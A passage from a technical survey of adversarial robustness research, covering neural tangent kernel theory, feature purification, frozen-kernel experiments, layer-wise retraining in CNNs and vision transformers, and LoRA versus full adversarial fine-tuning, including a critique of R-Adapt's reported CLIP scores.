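The neural tangent kernel measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output for x. In an infinitely wide network with suitable starting weights and a low learning rate, the kernel stays constant throughout training. In ordinary networks it changes quickly at first and then slows down. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) reports that on CIFAR-10 the kernel moves further under adversarial training than under ordinary training but settles after fewer epochs. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) tracks a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and reports that the kernel is almost unchanged between about epochs 10 and 100. Adversarial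 training from a random start is therefore not lazy at first but may become nearly lazy later.

Tsilivis and Kempe also tested whether a fixed kernel already contains enough robust features. They split the kernels of infinitely wide networks into features, ranked these by robustness and kept only the most robust. The features they kept gave some robustness in telling cars from planes, but they could not get useful accuracy on the ten digits of MNIST without losing robustness.

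### A theorem about random starting weights

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved that lazy networks of one kind are never robust. These networks have two layers and sort inputs of length 1 into two classes by the sign of

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ aₛ · ReLU(wₛ · x)

The sum runs over m neurons. Each aₛ is fixed at random as +1 or −1, and each wₛ starts as a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. Training may move each wₛ by at most C₀/√m, where C₀ is a constant.

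For any given input, with high probability over the random starting weights, a single gradient step on the input, with length on the order of 1/√d, changes the decision of every network in this region. An attacker with a budget of about that size therefore causes errors on at least 90% of inputs, again with high probability. The resulting 10% ceiling on robust accuracy holds for any data distribution and any training method, including adversarial training, as long as the weights stay this close to their start.

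The proof shows that the output is of order 1, because the random terms mostly cancel, but that its gradient with respect to the input has a length of at least √d/4, which is at least 7 for 784 pixels. If the output is 1, a step of about 0.14 against the gradient brings it to zero, as long as the gradient stays roughly constant along the way, which the proof also establishes. This sensitivity comes from the random starting weights, not the task. Moving every neuron by C₀/√m changes the output by at most C₀ and switches only about √m of the m neurons on or off, which is too few to cancel the gradient.

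A network's weights can move far without making it robust. Multiplying them all by 100 moves them a long way but leaves every decision the same, so Wang and colleagues extend the theorem to every positive multiple of the networks in the region. They also point out that a convergence proof for adversarial training by Gao and colleagues (2019) assumed that a robust classifier exists in the lazy regime, which the new theorem suggests may not be true.

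The theorem applies only to extremely wide networks. The width m must be at least d^2.4, about 8.8 million neurons for 784 pixels, and at most C₄ · exp(d^0.24), where C₄ is an unspecified constant. If C₄ were 1, a width could meet both conditions only for inputs with about 3 million dimensions or more.

Experiments with 1,000 to 100,000 neurons nevertheless agreed with the theory. Wang and colleagues trained networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 1, using MNIST images resized to between 25 and 784 pixels. In ordinary training, they stopped when any neuron's weights left the allowed region. All the networks had less than 1% error on clean images, and the perturbation needed to change a decision shrank roughly as 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels. Allowing the weights to move further made the networks harder to attack.

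They then trained networks against PGD and, after each step, moved any neuron that had left the region back to its edge. For perturbations of length 0.2 on full-size images, the networks resisted PGD completely when neurons could move slightly more than 25/√m. With a smaller region, robust accuracy quickly fell to zero. For 1,000 neurons, this threshold is about 0.79, or 3% of the starting length of each neuron's weight vector, which is about 28. Moving each neuron that far was enough for robustness on this easy task, so a network can leave the lazy region while its weights change little relative to their starting length.

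### How adversarial training purifies features

In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, about k of d patterns are active in any input, and the label is the sign of a weighted sum of the patterns' strengths. Adversarial training starts from weights that clean training has already shaped. In these weights, a typical neuron combines one strong pattern with a dense mixture of all the others.

Early in training, some neurons happen to match one pattern slightly better than the other patterns, and gradient descent strengthens that match. Each step also adds a little of the weighted sum of all the patterns to the neurons' weights, because this direction agrees with the label on average. Unlike clean training, adversarial training removes the resulting mixture, because the mixture is harmful only under attack.

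In a simplified example, there are 10,000 patterns at right angles to each other. Of these, 25 are active, 15 with strength 0.2 and 10 with strength −0.2, so the input has length 1 and a true score of 1. One neuron detects each pattern. It passes on its value if the magnitude is above 0.1 and outputs zero otherwise. Each neuron also contains 0.0025 of every other pattern. The attacker lowers the strength of every pattern by 0.002, a perturbation of length 0.2.

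| Classifier | Score on the clean input | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with dense mixtures | 1.06 | −0.24 |
| Pure neurons | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Linear sum of all patterns, without thresholds | 1.00 | −19 |

The mixtures help slightly on the clean input, but under attack they lower each neuron's value by another 0.05. Across 25 active neurons, this is enough to reverse the decision. Without the mixtures, the attack can affect the score only through the 25 active patterns, because the thresholds block the other 9,975. A linear classifier has no thresholds, so all 10,000 small changes add up.

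Allen-Zhu and Li prove that models with fixed features fail in a similar way. They consider the NTK of their two-layer network at its random starting weights, with any choice of coefficients and any number of neurons up to a fixed power of d. Even when a linear classifier could separate the clean data perfectly, an attacker who changes each coordinate by at most 1/k¹⁰⁰ can reduce every such model to about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Adversarial training of the actual network gives near-perfect robustness to much larger changes, of about 1/k^1.76. Like the theorem of Wang and colleagues, this result is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The proof relies on random features, so it does not cover the kernel of a network that has already learned the patterns.

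The change that adversarial training has to make to such a trained network can be small. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the squared distance the weights move, as a share of their squared length, tends to zero as d grows. In the example, removing the mixture moves each neuron by about a quarter of its length and turns it by 14 degrees.

This is consistent with the distance argument of Wang and colleagues, because the two results measure from different starting points and on different scales. As the network gets wider, the lazy region in Wang and colleagues' theorem shrinks towards zero relative to the length of the weights. A change of a few percent can therefore be small in Allen-Zhu and Li's sense and still lie well outside that region. But Allen-Zhu and Li's result undermines the idea that a standard network's weights must move far for it to become robust.

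The experiments on deep networks give weaker support than the theorem does. Allen-Zhu and Li offer a cosine similarity of 0.8 as an example of how closely a neuron's weights should match before and after adversarial training. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by about 63% of their length. In their layer-by-layer test on ResNet-34, they also froze the layers below the one they examined at adversarially trained weights. They stopped the final adversarial training once accuracy matched its earlier level, because the neurons might otherwise have changed much more. The small changes they observed therefore don't show how far the weights have to move when every layer of the backbone starts from standard training.

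Starting from a network trained on clean images does no harm when adversarial training can change all the weights. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 adversarially trained from such a starting point reached 46.0% accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack at 8/255, compared with 45.7% when it started from random weights.

### Robustness on a frozen kernel

Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, tested fixed features that come from trained networks. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, either on clean or on attacked images, and then froze its kernel. In a second stage, they trained the linear model

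f(x) = (w − w₀) · ∇_w f(x; w₀)

where w₀ now stands for the weights at the end of the first stage. They left out the first network's own output, so that any robustness had to come from the frozen features and the second stage. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD at 4/255.

| Source of the frozen kernel | Second stage on clean images | Second stage on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
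| Random starting weights | 34.11 / 0.00 | 10.46 / 6.27 |
| Clean training, 100 epochs | 85.06 / 41.41 | 84.85 / 76.15 |
| Adversarial training, 100 epochs | 79.65 / 55.46 | 81.23 / 57.50 |

Ordinary adversarial training of all the weights reached 81.58% clean and 51.77% robust accuracy. The random kernel failed, as the theory predicts. The highest robust accuracy, 76.15%, came from adversarial training on the kernel of a network trained only on clean images. If that figure is right, the fixed features of a standard network can support a very robust classifier, and the results for random kernels do not extend to trained ones.

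Loo and colleagues have no clear explanation for the result. They suggest that the model may learn the broad structure of the task during clean training and then adjust the details during adversarial training, or that training only linear coefficients may be more stable.

There are good reasons to doubt the 76%. Loo and colleagues tested only with PGD and acknowledge that nobody has shown it to be reliable against linearised networks. The clean-trained kernel gave 41% robust accuracy even when neither stage used attacked images, although the ordinary network it came from had almost no robust accuracy. The 41% varied by about 10 points either way over three runs. Attacks computed on the linear models transferred poorly to ordinary networks. Loo and colleagues take this as a sign that the two use different features, but attacks that were too weak would also transfer poorly.

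A similar model has shown false robustness before. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), adding a trainable front end to a frozen classifier made the combined network unusually resistant to gradient attacks without reducing its clean accuracy. The paper presents evidence that the cause was gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but following the gradients does not find them. This happened even though the network was fully differentiable and had none of the components that usually cause masking. An attack that uses no gradients, such as Square Attack, would be a useful check for the same problem in the frozen kernels.

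Tsilivis and Kempe got a less favourable result from a related experiment. They adversarially trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, switched to its linear approximation at the start or after 25 or 50 epochs, and continued adversarial training. Progress stagnated compared with ordinary adversarial training, and earlier switches left a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy. They did not try a kernel from clean training, so their result does not directly contradict the 76% figure.

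Loo and colleagues also measured how much the kernel changes during training, which does not depend on the strength of an attack at test time. When they switched from clean to adversarial training after 50 epochs, the kernel changed much less than it had at the start of clean training. This suggests that a clean-trained network is already closer to a robust one than a random network is, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's account.

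### What carries over to LoRA

None of these papers tested LoRA or a transformer. The theorem of Wang and colleagues is the hardest to transfer, because its proof depends on the random starting weights. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also assumes a random start when it extends its analysis of fragile networks to the lazy regime. A pretrained network may already be robust, and then its weights need not move at all for it to stay robust on its original task. Any minimum distance must therefore depend on the starting weights. The theorem would also require a width of about 8.4 million for 768 inputs, whereas the MLP blocks of ViT-Base expand 768 numbers to 3,072.

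LoRA also does not confine the weights to a small region, because the entries of B start at zero but can grow to any size. In the example with 10,000 patterns, a single rank-one update of norm 25 could remove the mixture from every neuron, while the whole weight matrix has a norm of about 103. If LoRA's updates are too small for robustness in practice, the cause is insufficient training, such as a low learning rate or too few steps.

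LoRA might still train lazily under some settings, and it would then have fewer features than trainable parameters. B starts at zero, so changing A initially has no effect on the output. In the linear approximation, A therefore keeps its random starting values and only B learns. The rank-32 LoRA of Yuan and colleagues would then have 2.36 million features, half its number of trainable parameters. Each is a random mixture of features available to full fine-tuning, which has about 85 million.

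Even if the 76% figure held under stronger attacks, it would be weak evidence about this case. Loo and colleagues used the features of all of the weights, about 11 million, in a ResNet-18 that had already learned the same CIFAR-10 task. Their linear model also doesn't correspond to any setting of the original network's weights, except approximately when the weights move very little.

The projection that Wang and colleagues used could directly test the role of distance in a pretrained transformer. One could run full adversarial fine-tuning from a standard backbone and, after each step, move the weights back to within a chosen distance of their pretrained values. If robust accuracy held up at the distances LoRA normally covers, distance could not explain the gap. If it fell sharply, the next step would be to train LoRA with a higher learning rate or larger scaling factor and see whether the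 gap narrowed.

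## Which layers have to change

A change to the weights can be described by which layers it affects, as well as by its rank and size. An adversarial perturbation is added to the pixels and usually grows as it passes from layer to layer. Early layers can weaken it before it grows, while late layers receive features that it has already altered. A lightweight method might therefore fail because it trains the wrong layers, even if it trains enough parameters.

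In convolutional networks first trained on clean images, adversarially retraining only the late layers does not produce robustness, but retraining only the early layers largely does on small images. The evidence on vision transformers is harder to interpret. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that a standard CLIP model becomes highly robust after small additions near its input, with all its original weights frozen. If that is right, frozen weights barely limit robustness, but the reported scores are probably much too high. In experiments with more reliable attacks, training only the first layer of a vision transformer gives very little robustness.

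### Retraining part of a convolutional network

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, retrained one part of a network while freezing the rest. They used two sizes each of VGG and ResNet convolutional networks, and divided each network into six modules at the points where it reduces the image's resolution. After training the whole network on clean images, they chose a cut-off, reset every module on one side of it to random weights, and trained those modules on attacked images. They also ran the reverse experiment, starting from an adversarially trained network and retraining one side on clean images.

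On CIFAR-10, a network was robust only if its early modules had last been trained on adversarial images. Adversarially retraining the late modules of a standard network did not make it robust. Retraining just the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness but barely changed its clean accuracy.

Moving the cut-off one layer at a time in ResNet-18 showed that the first layer brought the largest gain, though no single layer was enough, and that the gains levelled off after about seven layers. Those seven layers hold only about 3% of the network's weights, while the last group of layers holds about 75%, so the number of retrained weights cannot explain why retraining early layers works and retraining late ones fails. In tests of every combination of modules, the median robust accuracy dropped whenever the combination left out the initial ones.

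Linear heads on standard features have almost no robustness, but this may be because a linear head is too weak. The late-layer runs help test this explanation, since moving the cut-off nearer the input leaves fewer layers frozen and makes the trainable classifier larger. Even a classifier of several convolutional modules, with all their weights trainable, failed to become robust when the first modules stayed frozen.

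Later layers matter more on larger images. On Imagenette, the early modules were still important, but the later ones contributed more than on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where Siddiqui and Breuel tested only ResNet-50, the middle modules also had a large effect. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that larger objects require the network to combine information from a wider area, and that the first modules have too few parameters for such a large dataset, but they did not test either explanation. The ImageNet runs also used single-step attacks in training and a perturbation budget of 4/255, compared with seven steps and 8/255 on the smaller datasets, so image size was not the only difference.

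Siddiqui and Breuel tested only against PGD with 200 steps and a single random start. They acknowledge that stronger attacks exist but argue that only the comparison between layers matters for their purpose. A stronger attack might still overturn their finding that retraining early layers works, though it could only confirm that retraining late layers fails.

They also looked at how attacks change the features inside a ResNet-50. They took the features at 100 random positions for each of 1,000 images, after each of four blocks, and plotted them in two dimensions. The features of clean and attacked images already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. Ordinary attacks thus seem to produce features unlike those of any clean image. This is consistent with Sabour and colleagues' finding that an attacker can imitate the features of a chosen image, because they designed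 their attack to do so, while PGD only raises the loss. A late layer trained to recognise the unusual features of one attack could still fail against an attacker who imitates normal ones.

### Moving robust layers into standard CLIP

Nie and colleagues studied the effect of layer position in vision transformers by moving parts of a robust network into a standard one. They used CLIP as a zero-shot classifier, which needs no training on the new task. CLIP converts the image and a description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", into vectors, then chooses the class whose vector is closest in direction to the image's.

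The robust parts came from two adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP. TeCoA trains the vision encoder, the part that turns images into vectors, to match attacked ImageNet images with the right class descriptions. FARE, which Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Robust CLIP*, needs no labels. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one, FARE minimises

max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

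The attacked image should get nearly the same vector that the original CLIP gives the clean image. Both methods start from standard CLIP and can change every encoder weight.

Nie and colleagues first compared how the layers of standard and robust CLIP represent the same images. The robust models' first block resembled no layer of standard CLIP. The early blocks of standard CLIP most resembled roughly the third to sixth blocks of the robust models, possibly because the robust models extract edges and textures later.

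They then replaced standard CLIP's modules with FARE's one after another, starting at the input. On Caltech256 at 4/255, replacing only the patch embedding raised robust accuracy from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention part of the first block raised it to 80.7%, and replacing the other blocks added little. Results on four other datasets and with TeCoA followed the same pattern. On datasets of flowers, food and cars, which differ more from the ImageNet images used in fine-tuning, replacing the deeper layers lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

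Two changes seemed to account for the robustness of the early modules. The robust patch embedding responds more strongly to low frequencies, which carry the broad shapes in an image, and less strongly to fine detail. The output of the robust first attention block depends little on the image. The block's outputs for a plain white image and 500 ordinary ones had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 in FARE, compared with 0.37 in standard CLIP. The robust block's attention also concentrated on blank, bright regions.

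Nie and colleagues suggest that white regions absorb small perturbations. This is doubtful, because an attacker can't brighten a white pixel but can still darken it by 4/255. A simpler explanation is that an attacker can't do much with a block whose output hardly depends on the image.

### A defence with every weight frozen

From these observations, Nie and colleagues built R-Adapt, which freezes all of CLIP's weights and adds two parts. One is a filter that blurs the image before it enters the network. It multiplies each frequency component of the image by

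exp( −D² / 2D₀² )

where D is the component's distance from zero frequency and D₀ is usually 40. The other part changes the output h of the first attention block to

ĥ = αA + βh

where A is a fixed array of numbers, one vector per token, that is the same for every image. In the simplest version, A is the block's own output for a white image, so the method needs no training at all. Another version takes A from a robust model such as FARE and sets β to zero, which cuts the first attention block off from the image completely. The residual connection still carries the image to the later layers.

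R-Adapt+ trains A on 2,000 attacked ImageNet images. For ViT-L/14, the version of CLIP that Schlarmann and colleagues use, A would contain about 263,000 numbers. The resulting model averages 67.0% clean accuracy over 16 datasets and 57.2% under attack at 4/255, compared with 56.2% and 52.8% for FARE. The version without training reaches 66.2% and 48.4%.

These results are the strongest recent challenge to the idea that frozen weights limit robustness. If they are accurate, a standard backbone already contains nearly everything it needs to be robust, and adding a blur and one constant array is enough to make it so. Unlike the denoisers that other researchers have placed in front of frozen classifiers, the filter has no trained parameters and doesn't rely on a vote over noisy copies of the input.

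### Checking the R-Adapt scores

The scores for FARE are a useful check because Schlarmann and colleagues also tested it. The table compares the averages, in percent. Schlarmann and colleagues averaged over 13 datasets and used both of AutoAttack's gradient attacks. Nie and colleagues' figures are for only one of these, the cross-entropy attack APGD-CE.

| Model | Tested by | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
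|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | Schlarmann and colleagues | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |
| FARE | Nie and colleagues | 56.2 | 53.3 | 52.8 |
| TeCoA | Schlarmann and colleagues | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| TeCoA | Nie and colleagues | 49.6 | 48.7 | 48.2 |
| R-Adapt, no training | Nie and colleagues | 66.2 | 54.1 | 48.4 |
| R-Adapt+ | Nie and colleagues | 67.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |

FARE loses 28.7 points at 4/255 in tests by its developers, Schlarmann and colleagues, but only 3.4 points in tests by Nie and colleagues. The choice of datasets cannot explain this difference. The two papers share 12 datasets, counting ImageNet, and FARE averages 32.0% on them at 4/255 in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests. To reach the 52.8% average that Nie and colleagues report over 16 datasets, it would need to average about 115% on the other four. Nie and colleagues trained their own copy of FARE, but they followed the same recipe,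 so their copy is unlikely to be far more robust than the original. A weaker attack in their tests is a more likely explanation.

Larger attack budgets also lower the scores surprisingly little. Under PGD, FARE scores 54.5% at 1/255, 54.2% at 2/255 and 53.7% at 4/255. Its success rate at finding the right caption for an image falls only from 78.3% without an attack to 77.3% at 4/255. Real robustness normally declines much faster. On ImageNet, R-Adapt+ loses 2.9 points at 4/255, while the adversarially trained ViT-B that Wu and colleagues list loses about 23.

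The ranking of the attacks is odd too. APGD-CE is an improved version of PGD, so it should usually do at least as much damage. But against R-Adapt without training, PGD lowers accuracy to 39.2% at 4/255 and APGD-CE only to 48.4%. In Nie and colleagues' main comparison, the scores labeled "AutoAttack" have the same averages as APGD-CE alone, so they are not the worst result over all the attacks. Under PGD, R-Adapt+ scores 53.5% and FARE 53.7%, so R-Adapt+ loses its 4.4-point lead. FAB, the part of AutoAttack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, gives each model the same average at 2/255 and 4/255. It leaves undefended CLIP at 27.7%, although the gradient attacks reduce CLIP to almost zero.

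One possible cause is that Nie and colleagues computed the perturbations on standard CLIP and then applied them to the other models. In describing their experiments, they give the attacks and budgets but don't say whether the gradients passed through the filter and the fixed array. Transferred perturbations would produce much the same pattern. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA, a model that describes images using CLIP's vision encoder, and lowered the quality score of its captions from 115.5 to 3.1. When they gave the same attacked images to LLaVA with a FARE encoder, it scored 105.3, about the same as on clean images. R-Adapt's scores fall faster than FARE's as the budget grows. This also fits the explanation, because R-Adapt shares all its weights with standard CLIP, so perturbations should transfer to it more easily.

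The training of R-Adapt+ could hide the same problem. For Qwen3-VL, another model that takes images and text, Nie and colleagues generated 2,000 attacked images using the undefended encoder and then trained the array on them. These images stayed fixed during training, unlike in ordinary adversarial training, so the array only had to counter perturbations designed for the undefended encoder.

The filter's results are also unlikely to hold against an attacker who knows about it. On Caltech256, the filter alone reportedly raises robust accuracy from 0% to 57.5%, and the filter and array together raise it to 82.5%. But the filter is a fixed, smooth function, so the attacker can compute gradients through it and put the perturbation into low frequencies. A 224 by 224 pixel image has about 15,000 independent frequency components within a distance of 40 from zero frequency, counting all three colours,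 and the filter keeps at least 61% of each one's strength. These components are about five times as numerous as the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, and attackers easily break standard networks on CIFAR-10.

The best evidence for R-Adapt is its accuracy under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. R-Adapt+ keeps 63.3% accuracy at 4/255, compared with 17.6% for undefended CLIP. If the attack queried the complete defended model, this shows some resistance to random search. It doesn't establish resistance to a good gradient attack, and it is weak evidence of any robustness if the perturbations were generated using standard CLIP.

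Outside researchers could not easily settle the matter when the paper appeared. In March 2026, the public *R-Adapt* repository contained only a promise to release the code, and no later re-evaluation seems to have appeared. Results for a similar defence show that the choice of attack can matter a lot. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) protects CLIP by editing the model and detecting attacked images. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 39.6% to 27.2% when the attack also tried to suppress the detector's response. R-Adapt has no detector, but an attack that ignored its filter and array would leave out even more of the defence.

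The same doubts apply to the experiment in which Nie and colleagues moved FARE's layers into standard CLIP, because it used the same kind of attack. Perturbations computed on standard CLIP would lose much of their effect as soon as the patch embedding changed, even if the new network were no more robust. The measurements of frequencies and attention do not depend on an attack's strength. They show that adversarial fine-tuning changes the early layers in a consistent way, but they do not measure how much robustness those changes provide.

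### Training single parts of a vision transformer

Yuan and colleagues tested layer position in a transformer more reliably, because they ran the full AutoAttack and their scores for full fine-tuning are in the usual range. They adversarially fine-tuned different parts of a standard ViT-B on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All the LoRA runs in the table use rank 32.

| Trained parts | Trainable parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
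|---|---|---|---|
| Patch embedding only | 0.04 million | 41.14% | 15.13% |
| Layer normalisation only | 0.04 million | 35.64% | 20.97% |
| LoRA in attention and MLP blocks | 4.72 million | 84.11% | 45.13% |
| The same, plus LoRA in the head | 4.74 million | 84.36% | 45.59% |
| The same, plus LoRA in the patch embedding | 4.74 million | 84.21% | 45.67% |
| LoRA in all these parts | 4.77 million | 85.55% | 46.26% |
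| FullLoRA (all these parts, with added normalisation) | 4.85 million | 87.12% | 46.94% |
| Every weight | 85.15 million | 82.83% | 48.26% |

Training the patch embedding alone gives 15.13% robust accuracy, only about 5 points more than always choosing the same class. It also gives less than half the clean accuracy that the network reaches with ordinary training. The new embedding has to filter out the attack and still produce tokens that the frozen blocks can use, and training did not find one that did both. On Imagenette, the same method reaches 24.80%, and full fine-tuning reaches 67.60%.

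This is very different from the jump to 55.0% that Nie and colleagues report for the embedding layer, but the two experiments are not directly comparable. Their budget was half as large, and they transplanted an embedding that had been trained together with the rest of a robust network. The parameter count for CIFAR-10 also implies patches of 4 by 4 pixels, while ViT-L/14 uses 14 by 14. A smaller patch leaves the embedding less able to separate broad shapes from fine detail.

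Adapting the patch embedding helps more when the later blocks can adapt too. Adding LoRA to it raises robust accuracy by 0.54 points with only about 26,000 more parameters, a larger gain than FullLoRA got from doubling its rank from 32 to 64. Adding LoRA to the head instead gives 0.46 points, so these results do not show that the early layers are especially important. Adding it to both gives 1.13 points, about the sum of the two separate gains. Most of these figures come from single runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be partly due to chance.

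Adapting the patch embedding recovers only about a sixth of LoRA's 3.1-point gap on this task, so freezing it explains little of the gap. LoRA already changes the first attention block, so the patch embedding and position vectors are the main learned parts that attacked images pass through before LoRA acts.

Position might matter more for other lightweight methods. With the adapters of Hua and colleagues, an attack passes through the patch embedding, the first attention block and the first MLP block before it reaches a trainable part. This could be one reason the adapters were much less robust than LoRA on CIFAR-10. But deep prompts act in the first attention block and were only 2.3 points better than the adapters. Reaching the early layers is evidently not enough if the method can change them only in a limited way.

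### The mismatch in layer normalisation

Yuan and colleagues added normalisation to LoRA because of differences they found between standard and adversarially trained ViT-B networks on CIFAR-10. They averaged the absolute values of each group of parameters in each of the 12 layers. The largest differences were in the scales and biases of the layer normalisation before the attention and MLP blocks. These parameters control how strongly each component of a token enters the next weight matrix, so the frozen matrices in a standard network receive inputs on a different scale from the matrices in an adversarially trained one.

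A low-rank update cannot easily correct such a difference, because changing the scales can amount to a full-rank change in the next weight matrix. LoRA at rank 32 could reproduce only part of that change, while training the scales directly would reproduce all of it.

FullLoRA does not correct the mismatch directly, however. Its new normalisation acts only on the input to BA, and the frozen matrix W still receives the token with the old scales. The new scales also add nothing that LoRA could not already do. If diag(a) is the matrix with the new scales a on its diagonal, then

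BA · diag(a) = B · (A · diag(a))

and training could have learned the matrix A · diag(a) in place of A. The added normalisation raises robust accuracy by 0.68 points and clean accuracy by 1.57 points, but the likelier reason is that it keeps the inputs to BA at a steady size, which makes A and B easier to train. That would make part of ordinary LoRA's gap a shortfall. A more direct way to fix the mismatch would be to train the existing scales and biases together with LoRA, at a cost of about 40,000 parameters.

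The table shows that training all the layer-normalisation parameters gives little robustness even though they occur at every depth, so correcting the scales is not enough by itself. Changing only the earliest layer, or making small changes throughout the network, gives much less robustness than LoRA, which can alter how the attention and MLP matrices combine the components of a token.

### Important layers in networks that are already robust

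Several methods train only the layers judged most important to robustness, but the best-known ones do this after adversarially training the whole network. They therefore show where a robust network is sensitive or overfits. Lightweight adaptation starts from a standard network, which may need to change in different layers.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, begin with an adversarially trained convolutional network. Their method, RiFT, gives each layer i a criticality score

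max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ 0.1‖θᵢ‖ of [ R(θ + Δ) − R(θ) ]

where R is the loss on attacked images, θᵢ is the layer's weights, and Δ changes only that layer. A high score means that changing the layer's weights by up to 10% of their length can do a lot of harm. To save time, the method computes the attacked images once and keeps them fixed while it searches for the worst Δ. RiFT then trains the layer with the lowest score on clean images and mixes its old and new weights to find the best compromise. This improves clean accuracy by about 1.5 points without reducing robustness.

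In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the least critical layer is in the second of four groups of layers, and fine-tuning a layer in the last group gives the worst trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. This experiment measures something different from Siddiqui and Breuel's, which is why the results seem to conflict. The layer where a change does the most damage is not necessarily the layer that must change to make the network robust. In the toy model, a head that uses only the robust coordinate x₁ is 90% accurate under attack. Reversing the sign of its weight would lower that to 10%, so the head is highly critical in the finished network. But if an earlier frozen layer discards x₁, no change to the head can make the network robust.

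RiFT also trains on clean images, to regain clean accuracy. It shows that some layers of a robust network can change without harm, but not that those layers could have kept their standard weights from the start, since adversarial training had already changed them.

CLAT and SAFER train selected layers on attacked images. CLAT, designed for convolutional networks, selects the layers whose features contribute most to the network's vulnerability and fine-tunes them on top of existing adversarial training. Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to vision transformers in *SAFER*. In their main experiments, they train a network briefly on clean images and then adversarially train all its weights. Next, they select about 5% of the layers, freeze the others and continue adversarial training, repeating the selection every ten epochs.

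SAFER selects the layers where the adversarial loss has the largest gradient and trains them with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. For DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, the highest-ranked layers on CIFAR-10 are numbers 11, 10, 13, 8 and 16. DeiT-Ti has only 12 blocks, so these numbers must count smaller units. If each weight matrix counts as one layer, they lie roughly between the second and fifth blocks, in the first half of the network but not at the very start.

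The table shows how much the choice of layers matters on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Network | Adversarial training of all layers | SAFER with selected layers | SAFER with random layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 43.62% | 50.12% | 45.38% |
| ViT-S | 46.37% | 50.12% | 46.19% |
| Swin-B | 46.89% | 52.00% | 44.38% |

Training selected layers does 4 to 8 points better than training random ones, which suggests that a layer's position matters at this stage of training. Gopal and colleagues attribute the advantage of training selected layers over training every layer to less overfitting. They also tested CLAT and RiFT on vision transformers, where both did worse than ordinary adversarial training. For example, CLAT lowered the PGD-20 accuracy of ViT-S from 50.86% to 46.12%. The layers that matter in a convolutional network may therefore be a poor guide to those that matter in a transformer.

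PGD overstates SAFER's benefit. DeiT-Ti with SAFER scores 68.50% under PGD-20 but 50.12% under AutoAttack, a gap of 18 points, compared with less than 5 after ordinary adversarial training. Gopal and colleagues argue that there is no gradient masking, because attacks transferred from other networks do less damage than attacks computed on the model itself. That test can detect severe masking, but the gap still means that PGD misses many adversarial examples. Their LoRA results call for the same caution because they report only PGD accuracy. With ordinary adversarial training, they report 60.70% for ViT-B with LoRA and 52.98% when every weight is trainable, whereas other groups find that training every weight gives higher robustness.

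Gopal and colleagues also applied SAFER from the first epoch, without adversarially training the whole network beforehand. Accuracy eventually became competitive with ordinary adversarial training, but improved much more slowly. This is closer to lightweight adaptation, although the selected layers could change every ten epochs, so training may have changed many more than 5% of the layers by the end. The sparse method of Wang and colleagues is closer still, because it starts from a standard backbone and selects its weights only once. The locations of those weights in the network would be better evidence about which layers have to change.

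### Necessary and sufficient changes

Making a cleanly trained network robust seems to require changing its early layers in practice, at least for convolutional networks. Siddiqui and Breuel let the late layers change freely, and attacks still broke the resulting network. Another training method might still find late layers that work. Ruling that out would require showing that there are enough collisions at the output of the frozen early layers, which nobody has done for these networks.

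Whether changing the early layers is also sufficient depends on how many can change and how freely. About seven fully trainable layers gave most of the available robustness in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, though only under PGD. On ImageNet, the middle layers mattered as well. In a ViT-B, changing the patch embedding alone is not enough with ordinary adversarial training. R-Adapt would show that changes near the input are sufficient even with all the original weights frozen, but only if it withstands attacks computed through the whole defended model.

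No experiment described here trains all the weights in only the first few blocks of a standard vision transformer and tests the model with AutoAttack. Such an experiment would separate the effect of layer position from that of low rank, and training the same number of late blocks would provide a comparison. If training the early blocks alone matched full fine-tuning, freezing the later blocks would not limit robustness. LoRA's remaining gap would then have to come from the limited form of its updates or from how it is trained, because LoRA already updates almost every layer.

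## Whether training, not the frozen weights, is at fault

Nobody has proved that LoRA's low rank limits robust accuracy. The robustness gap may instead come from training, because LoRA's matrices A and B may have a robust setting that ordinary adversarial fine-tuning doesn't find. Test scores alone can't show which explanation is right. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning scores about 48% under AutoAttack and LoRA about 45%. The highest achievable score might be 55% for both methods, which would leave full fine-tuning 7 points short and LoRA 10. Or LoRA's highest achievable score might be 46%, which would leave it only 1 point short.

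Training can certainly fall short by much more than 3 points, with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. But this explains the gap only if training falls further short with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, which is less clear.

### Runs that collapsed

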